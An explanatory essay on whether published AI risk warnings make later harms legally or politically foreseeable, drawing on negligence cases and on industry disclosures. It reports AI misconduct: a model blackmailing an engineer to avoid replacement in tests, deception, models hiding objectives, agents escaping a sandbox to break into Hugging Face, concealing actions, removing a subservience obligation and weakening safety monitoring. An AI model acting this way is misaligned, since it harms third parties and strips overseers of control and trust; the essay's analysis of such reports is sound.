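# Whether published AI risk warnings make later harms foreseeable in law and politics

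## What foreseeability means in law and in politics

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated a harm of that kind, given the knowledge available at the time. The idea is central to negligence, the area of law under which people claim compensation when someone else's carelessness injures them. In politics there is no fixed test. Voters, legislators and public inquiries call a harm foreseeable if they think those in office should have seen it coming.

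Both senses of foreseeability matter for artificial intelligence because many researchers, governments and AI companies have published warnings about it. The companies' warnings appear in system cards, which report a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. When a harm of the kind described in these warnings occurs, can the developer, or the official responsible for oversight, still claim that nobody could have foreseen it?

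*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a user who gives a newly released model an innocent goal, such as making money, which the model pursues by hacking into bank accounts. Suppose, in a variation on this scenario, that the developer's system card had reported similar break-ins during testing, with damage to the computers involved. Some months after release, the model is working for a customer when it breaks into the network of a cold-storage company. The refrigeration controls crash and a warehouse of vaccines spoils. The storage company sues, and the developer replies that no one could have predicted this intrusion, at this company, with this result, but that defence may fail even if it is true.

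### The elements of negligence

US courts generally require five elements for a negligence claim, which Abungu (2026) lists in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* as duty of care, breach of duty, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. Some courts count four because they treat the two kinds of cause as one. The storage company would have to show that each element is more likely than not to be present.

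Two of these elements do not depend on foreseeability. One is injury, or damage, which means that someone has suffered a loss of a type that courts recognise. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but cannot be sued for negligence. Spoiled vaccines are property damage, which courts readily accept. If the storage company had lost only profits while its systems were down, many courts would have dismissed the claim as pure economic loss.

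The developer's carelessness is a factual cause of the loss if the vaccines would have survived without it. The developer might argue that no additional safeguard would have stopped the intrusion, and even a very candid system card may give the plaintiff little help on that point. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a more basic difficulty in that some victims will never find out that an AI system played any part in their loss.

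Foreseeability matters in the remaining elements, but it refers to something different in each. For duty, the question is often which people were at risk. For breach, it is how large the risk was, and for proximate cause, it is whether the harm that occurred was of the kind the defendant risked. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, writes of the concept's "accordion-like meaning". Much confusion about AI warnings comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

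### Duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person or class of people. Judges, not juries, decide whether it exists. The classic American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two railroad guards helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train. The parcel, which contained fireworks, fell and exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, injuring her.

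The court dismissed her claim. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that nothing about the parcel, which was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, revealed its contents. Even if the guards had been careless with the passenger's property, he reasoned, they had not wronged a woman standing many feet away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable dangers, and that proximate cause should limit liability.

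If the parcel had been labeled "fireworks", the guards would have had notice of a danger to people on the platform, and Cardozo's reasoning would have lost its main support. A system card is like such a label, except that the defendant wrote it. People may still dispute who was within range of the danger. Choi expects that developers who offer AI services free to the public will sometimes deny owing any duty to distant victims they could not have had in mind at release, and that some courts may agree.

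Other courts do not consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, disapproves of using it for that purpose. The Arizona Supreme Court also rejected this use of foreseeability in *Susan Gipson v Kasey* (2007), in which a man gave his prescription painkillers to a co-worker, whose boyfriend took them with alcohol and died. The court reasoned that whether a particular injury was foreseeable depends on the facts of the case, which are for the jury to decide. It also thought that relying on foreseeability tends to hide a judge's real reasons for finding or refusing a duty. It instead based the duty on the statutes against passing on prescription drugs.

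Wisconsin starts from Andrews's dissent, so everyone there owes a duty of ordinary care. In *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance* (2009), employees of a tank manufacturer had built an unpressurised oil tank from scrap metal as a private side job. The tank's owner later had it fitted for compressed air, and years afterwards it exploded and injured a worker. The lower court held that the manufacturer owed the worker no duty because nobody could have foreseen this. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did owe a duty, but still dismissed the claim. Because the manufacturer forbade side jobs on pressurised tanks and cut holes in scrapped tanks, and the foreseeable risk was so small, no reasonable jury could find that it had been careless.

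Moving foreseeability out of the duty stage mostly shifts the decision from judge to jury, because juries normally decide breach. It does not guarantee that a plaintiff wins, or make duty automatic everywhere. Arizona courts look for a recognised relationship between the parties or for a public policy, usually one found in a statute, so published AI warnings would not create a duty there. Abungu, drawing on a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, reports that nearly all state courts then still weighed foreseeability when deciding on duty, and that little has changed since, although New Mexico and Kentucky have abandoned the practice.

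### Breach

Breach means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The *Restatement* directs attention to three things: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk. This is a version in words of the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). With B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the loss and L for its size, the defendant should take the precaution if

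B < P × L

Zipursky emphasizes the word "foreseeable" in the *Restatement*'s version. After an accident, experts may be able to work out what P and L really were, but the jury must judge them as a reasonable person would have done beforehand. In the cold-storage case, the system card is strong evidence on P, since a developer that recorded break-ins in its own tests can hardly put their probability at zero, but it is much weaker evidence on B.

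At this stage, no one needs to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Their liability for damages will differ greatly, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

The standard is also objective. According to Choi, courts would expect every AI modeller, including an unpaid hobbyist, to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and would not excuse ignorance of a commonly used technique. They would not require anyone to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. This distinction matters for warnings because they range from textbook knowledge to speculative papers that few practitioners have read.

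### Proximate cause and the kind-of-harm rule

Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the breach. The leading Commonwealth decision is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* after the ship. In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The works manager stopped the welding and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue. The answer and his own belief about furnace oil satisfied him that it was. According to the Privy Council, two days after the spill molten metal ignited cotton waste floating on debris, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned.

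*Re Polemis*, an English precedent of 1921, made a careless defendant liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The wharf's owners had themselves insisted at trial that the spill must have been petrol, because it burned. The oil had also fouled their slipways, but carelessly causing that damage did not make the operators liable for fire damage, which was of a different kind. If the oil industry had circulated a notice in 1950 that furnace oil can burn on water, the judge could hardly have made the same finding.

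Two years later, the House of Lords applied the rule in favour of an injured claimant in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for their tea, leaving an open manhole under a canvas tent with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts had rejected the claim for that reason. The Lords allowed it because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. Lord Reid held that a defendant is not excused merely because "a known source of danger" caused an accident in an unpredictable way. Nor did it matter that the burns were far worse than anyone would have expected.

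So the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its mechanism and extent need not be. *Hughes* helps the cold-storage company. The system card identified the source of danger (a model that breaks into computers), so the developer's failure to predict the route into this particular network would count for little. The developer would prefer *The Wagon Mound*, and would argue that damaged computers are one kind of harm and spoiled vaccines another. The outcome would then depend on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. In *Hughes*, Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion too fine to accept, yet the distinction between fouling by oil and burning by oil had decided *The Wagon Mound*. No formula settles how broad the description should be. Abungu notes that plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms and defendants will emphasize the particular chain of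 events.

These British and Commonwealth rulings do not bind American courts, though many use a similar test of whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. According to Choi, the precise manner of injury is unimportant under US law. Abungu is more cautious and lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim can still fail. The *Restatement* favors asking whether the harm resulted from the very risks that made the conduct careless. If a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on somebody's foot, he is not liable for the bruise, even though it was foreseeable, because his act was negligent for the risk of a shooting. By the same logic, a mention in a system card is not enough, because the risk must also be one that made releasing the model careless.

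If a criminal had directed the model at the storage company, the developer would call the crime an intervening cause. Under the modern trend, such a cause defeats liability only if it was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger, will tend to make such misuse foreseeable. They also describe foreseeability as pliable. Courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee.

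### Actual and constructive knowledge

The trial judge in *The Wagon Mound* found that the ship's operators did not know that the oil would burn on water and "could not reasonably be expected to have known" it. The finding covers both actual knowledge, which is what the defendant knew, and constructive knowledge, which is what a court treats the defendant as knowing because it should have known it. Either is enough to make a risk foreseeable in negligence, and reasonable care can include taking steps to find out about a risk.

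A warning in an academic journal is, at most, evidence of constructive knowledge until someone shows that the developer read it, while the developer's system card is evidence of actual knowledge. *Gipson* also involved actual knowledge. The man with the painkillers knew that mixing them with alcohol could kill, and he had earlier refused to give any to the eventual victim because he thought him too immature.

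The difference matters most for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Courts typically reserve them for defendants who consciously disregarded a known danger, which excludes those who were unaware of it, even culpably. Some formulations require more. Andrews remarked in his *Palsgraf* dissent that punitive damages depended on "actual malice" and not on merely reckless conduct. Knowledge alone would not satisfy either test, since a developer that recorded a risk and then worked hard to reduce it knew of the risk but hardly disregarded it.

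### Foresight in politics

Political accountability means answering for one's conduct to a forum, such as a legislature or an electorate, that can impose consequences. These range from an uncomfortable hearing to the loss of office. Suppose the minister responsible for AI had received the same system card and done nothing before the vaccines spoiled.

Inaction is often a good defence in a negligence suit. A passer-by generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, and Zipursky explains that under the *Restatement*, even highly foreseeable harm does not create a duty to act where none existed. A legislative committee can blame a minister without finding such a duty or showing that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Its members may treat a vague warning about dangerous AI agents as ample notice, or they may forgive a minister for ignoring a precise one if the risk had sounded fanciful to everybody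 at the time.

Courts also try to exclude hindsight. In *The Wagon Mound*, the Privy Council said that "after the event even a fool is wise" and that only the foresight of a reasonable person could determine responsibility. Voters have no such rule and may judge a minister by what they have learned since the event. They also don't have to give reasons that an appeal court could review.

Political accountability also covers a wider range of harms than tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that tort law can deal well with damage such as election interference, which is hard to express as injury or property loss to a particular plaintiff. A minister could lose office over such a harm without a court ever deciding whether it was foreseeable.

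## What the published AI warnings say, and how specific they are

Published warnings about AI go back more than a decade and range from a single sentence about human extinction to a day-by-day account of one break-in. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, claim that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks "as loudly as AI". But preventing a harm requires knowing roughly what it will look like and what would make it less likely, and the most famous warnings offer little help with either. It is also often hard to prove who read them.

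### Executives' statements since 2015

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called on governments to regulate its development. Elon Musk, who now runs the AI developer SpaceX, had compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in 2023 he spoke of "civilization destruction". These statements name the largest possible harm but give almost no detail about how it would happen. They reached the general public, but only the speakers and those who reported their words certainly knew of them at the time.

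Many of these quotations reappear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four advocacy groups drew up against five AI companies in November 2026. The plaintiffs quote selectively, which sometimes makes a statement sound more pointed than it was. For instance, they write that Altman "prep[s] for survival" because AI might attack us. In the 2016 *New Yorker* profile they cite, he also worried about a lethal synthetic virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

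According to the complaint, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his figure as between 10% and 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The two accounts differ about the harm as well as the odds, because the future could go really badly without human extinction. Either figure is Amodei's personal judgment and can't be checked against a record of past cases.

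Amodei has been more specific on other occasions. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might within a few years help many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, and he asked for a system of testing and auditing for powerful new models. The harm is recognisable, a legislature could enact the precaution, and the senators in the room received the warning. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that could take over the entire internet.

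Amodei's broader essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out to map the coming risks and to begin "a battle plan to defeat them". It also warns against treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him doubting whether our social and political systems "possess the maturity" to wield the power that AI will bring. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made milder remarks about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, and about keeping humanity in control of superintelligent systems.

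Employees have warned their own employers too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his comments. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied by pointing to the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen safeguards. The reply proves that Anthropic received the warning, which is rarely so clear with a public statement.

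### Joint statements by experts and governments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of three leading developers, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The sentence did not specify how AI might cause extinction, and proposed no precaution beyond giving the problem priority.

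In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They wrote that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, through measures such as testing and evaluation. They also promised to cooperate on research and on policies suited to the risks.

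These governments wrote the Bletchley warning themselves, so nobody has to prove that they received it. It is more specific than the extinction statement because it names fields in which harm may occur and distinguishes misuse from loss of control. But officials could not have learned from it which models were dangerous, how likely the harms were, or which test a model should pass.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Some thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel, so the governments have a traceable connection to the report. The report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and reviewed the evidence on each.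 According to the report, AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and experts disagreed about what would come later.

The second edition, published in February 2026, identifies AI agents as a source of heightened risk because they act on their own, which gives people less opportunity to intervene before a mistake does damage. It also reports that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour after release. Both editions discuss safeguards such as evaluations and monitoring at length, including their limits. Neither recommends particular policies, because the governments had asked for an assessment of the science. An official who read the 2026 edition would know which problems to ask a developer about, but not whether a particular company's next model was safe to release.

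### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the main risks to investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The chief executive and a majority of the directors must sign the filing, so Anthropic's leaders had received these warnings by the time they issued them. Regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission also received them, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

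By Ortutay's count, the risk factors fill 93 of the original filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Nearly all press reports quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the whole sentence, which is more guarded. Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks if developers build and run them without appropriate safeguards. It does not say there that its current products endanger humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

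Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic is more definite about its own models. It told investors that the most capable ones "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It called its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and acknowledged that some had already failed to stop people determined to get around them. As Nolan reports, it also warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so their misbehaviour inside the company could introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic added that the models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline.

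The first amendment made one of these warnings more urgent. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's internal estimates suggested that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its responsible scaling policy for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Meeting it could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic also warned, in the original and again in the second amendment, that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

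Anthropic wrote its IPO filing for investors, and this affects how it describes harms and precautions. A passage about rogue AI systems typically ends with damage to the company's reputation or business, even where other people would suffer first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests show it needs more work. The filing treats this precaution as a risk factor because it could weaken the company's competitive position.

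One disclosure concerns past events. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

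### System cards and risk reports

System cards can give measured rates, which no prospectus or declaration does, but those rates can come from very different tests. For the Claude Opus 4 card, of May 2025, Anthropic placed the model in an invented company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values. For the GPT-5 card, of August 2025, OpenAI looked for deception, such as the model claiming to have done work it had not done, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. It flagged about 2.1% of the responses that GPT-5 gave after reasoning, compared with 4.8% for o3, an earlier model.

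OpenAI's lower figure may be more useful for predicting everyday harm, because it comes from realistic conversations. Even a small percentage means many deceptive answers when millions of people use a product, though most of them are presumably harmless. Anthropic built its scenario so that blackmail was almost the model's only alternative to being replaced. The 84% therefore shows that the model was capable of blackmail, but not how often customers would encounter it. The precautions also differed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not finish a task, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections aimed mainly at weapons misuse and theft of the model, not at blackmail.

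Anthropic's later disclosures were more closely tied to physical danger. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where they operated a computer. This included knowingly supporting, "in small ways", efforts to develop chemical weapons, as quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). When a test prompt told Opus 4.6 to single-mindedly pursue one narrow objective, it also seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. Anthropic judged the risk from models acting largely on their own to be low but not negligible.

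Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It paired the new estimate with a specific precaution, saying that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing one. Events had therefore changed the company's published forecast within months. However, readers may attach quite different probabilities to the word "low".

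OpenAI published a different kind of warning about Astra, a model it was introducing in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's tests found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, could reveal about possible misbehaviour. A developer relying on the chain of thought to catch misconduct should therefore expect to miss more of it. The warning is about a safeguard and does not identify any injury that could result.

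### Reports of incidents

An incident gives much stronger notice than a prediction of the same event. It shows that the predicted harm can happen, at least for one system under one set of conditions, so readers no longer have to judge whether the forecaster is right about that case. Those conditions usually suggest where to look for a remedy. An incident also creates records, such as alerts and log entries, that investigators can use to work out who knew what and when. However, the notice is narrower. A break-in by AI agents is good evidence that agents may break in again, but it doesn't tell us much about the risk of pandemics or human extinction.

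*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, contains 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and acted to conceal this or avoid detection. METR collected the first cases for a report on frontier AI risk covering February and March 2026. The total does not show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many similar cases went unnoticed.

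OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a single case, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the report, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without access to the public internet.

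The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task that it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet by breaking into an internal server that supplied software packages, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server requesting that any agent with a copy of a missing file upload it. Others found such notes and began to use the server as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

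A month later, on 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused a server outage. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, disconnected the compromised server, closed the routes it had identified and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began to escape again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

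The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test problems. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they combined these with flaws in the company's systems to break in. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the attack with the help of its AI-assisted monitoring and made it public on 16 July. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its side until 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and published its first account on 21 July.

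This chronology is far more informative about notice than any executive's prediction. About six weeks before the intrusion, some OpenAI employees had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand what it meant. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that this is clear "with the benefit of hindsight".

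OpenAI also argues that the conditions were unusual. The research model was a prototype the company never meant to release, and the agents ran without the safeguards on its public products. Those are good reasons not to judge the danger to ordinary customers by this incident. They are much less reassuring about other companies that test powerful models in the same way, and OpenAI itself says the lessons apply to the entire industry. It presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and set out a plan covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It had already stopped giving new research tasks the shared login that the agents had misused.

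OpenAI later disclosed more, partly under outside pressure. After a press report about agents that had run a message board on a German wiki, the company said it had seen early signs of unintended internet use before the Hugging Face intrusion and had already published some of them, including in material on GPT-5.6. It had considered the wiki case similar to examples it had already shared. In the same reply, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training and testing, and promised a framework.

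OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under the framework, and in one case an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June.

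OpenAI has also used such failures to design precautions. In a separate account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI says that incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model and rebuild its safety system. Its engineers built new tests from the failures they had observed, and found that models which did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. No general forecast could have provided the material for those tests. But the cause of an incident may remain unclear even after it happens. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said that it had no satisfying explanation.

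## The view that documented warnings end the plea of surprise

The simplest reply to a developer that claims a harm took it by surprise is that someone had already described the danger in print. That reply succeeds in court only if the law treats the developer as knowing what others have published and does not excuse it because the details of the accident were new. American judges have largely accepted both points. European product law is stricter, because it requires the producer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

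### An expert's knowledge

The Fifth Circuit's *Clarence Borel, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation et al* (1973) is a landmark ruling on what a manufacturer must know. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. After work he blew asbestos dust out of his nose "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 a biopsy showed that he had asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. A year later surgeons removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before the trial, and his widow continued the suit against six manufacturers.

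The medical literature described the danger of inhaling asbestos decades before 1968, which is about when the manufacturers argued it first became foreseeable. In 1924 a British doctor named Cooke reported a case of asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. Britain investigated its textile factories in 1928 and 1929, and by the mid-1930s doctors generally accepted that the dust was hazardous. Reports of the disease in American insulation workers appeared as early as 1934. In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions. One expert witness spoke of "dozens and dozens" of articles from before 1935, and an expert called by the manufacturers agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s.

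In 1945 a reassuring study by Fleischer, Drinker and colleagues found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in Navy shipyards and called the work "relatively safe". But 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. Twenty years later Irving Selikoff and colleagues found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the insulation workers they examined, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. AI developers will often be able to cite reassuring research too, but the shipyard study did not protect the asbestos manufacturers from liability, partly because Fleischer and Drinker had recommended ventilation and respirators.

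The Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must at least keep up with scientific discoveries and is presumed to know what they reveal. It must also test its products, more thoroughly when the danger is greater, and may not wait for others "to sound the hue and cry". None of the six companies had tested how its products affected the people who installed them. The jury could therefore find that the danger was foreseeable when the companies sold the products that injured Borel, even if their managers had not read the research.

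Borel's widow sued the makers of physical goods, but Abungu notes that American courts seem increasingly open to treating AI systems as products, citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) as one example. The expert-knowledge rule would add little in the cold-storage case, because the system card already proves what the developer knew. The rule matters more for a developer that has published nothing. A court could treat that company as knowing about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in detail, and about the cases in METR's catalogue. The company could reply that those incidents involved other developers' models, but the Fifth Circuit relied on early asbestos research in a case about insulation even though much of that research concerned textile workers.

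The duty to test closes a gap left by a rule about published knowledge. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will misbehave, because its behaviour differs from a human's in unexpected ways. Developers could find out more with enough time and money, but they currently have the least incentive to do so. If courts counted only what a developer knew, they would reward it for not investigating. Rane wants courts to ask how responsibly each party acted on its knowledge of the system's tendencies. Rane would also let developers strengthen their position by publishing analyses of a model's behaviour and submitting the model to independent tests.

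A developer that publishes a frank system card can fairly say it has done better than the asbestos companies, whose main fault was silence. Three of the six never warned anyone, and the other three added labels only in 1964 or 1966, by which time Borel's illness was irreversible. Those three warned that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and advised workers to avoid breathing the dust. The Fifth Circuit called that advice "black humor" because insulation workers had no way to follow it.

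How much this helps the developer depends on who is harmed. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a worker has a right to decide whether to take a risk, so a warning must be of a kind likely to reach the people who use the product. A customer who reads the system card before giving a model access to its network can make that decision. The cold-storage company never used the model, so it had no such choice. It would have to argue that the developer was careless in releasing or failing to control the model. The card would then be evidence that the developer knew of the risk, and a poor substitute for a safeguard.

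### Whether an opaque model excuses its developer

A developer with an expert's knowledge may still argue that no expert predicted this particular accident. The kind-of-harm rule already weakens that defence, and several legal scholars want courts to apply the rule broadly to AI. Abungu describes two of their proposals. Gabriel Weil accepts that some failures are much harder to foresee than others, especially when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend or a criminal misuses it. He wants judges to interpret foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch, working in law and economics, thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. He believes negligence law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Under either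 proposal, the accident's odd details would do little to help the developer in the cold-storage case.

Other scholars doubt that foreseeability can work as a legal test for systems whose own developers do not understand them. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents to collect material, and these copy vast amounts of copyrighted work. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and because the system acted autonomously, both the user and the developer can say that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying. To get around this defence, Mukherjee and Chang would examine the system's apparent goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of fault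 by the people responsible for it.

Abungu disputes that opacity is simply a fact about AI. Engineers always leave things out when they define a problem, a practice computer scientists call abstraction. The designer of a coffee machine, for instance, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans were grown. A developer that builds a model on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, lets the training process find whatever internal rules produce the most accurate results. In exchange, it gives up much of its ability to explain those results. A simpler design, such as a decision tree, would be easier to understand but less capable.

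Abungu also considers a model's autonomy to be the developer's choice. In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies a reward and leaves the model to learn how to earn it, rather than prescribing its conduct in every situation. Abungu thinks it unfair for the developer to then escape liability because that conduct was unpredictable. He adds that courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made it hard for the plaintiff to obtain evidence.

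Developers might respond that they spend heavily on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem that the companies created by putting performance first. He is also unimpressed by the argument that the whole industry builds models the same way, since courts have long held that a common practice can be careless. He calls the next objection persuasive, that unpredictability is partly intrinsic to very complex systems, but answers that more reflective design choices could still reduce the problem significantly.

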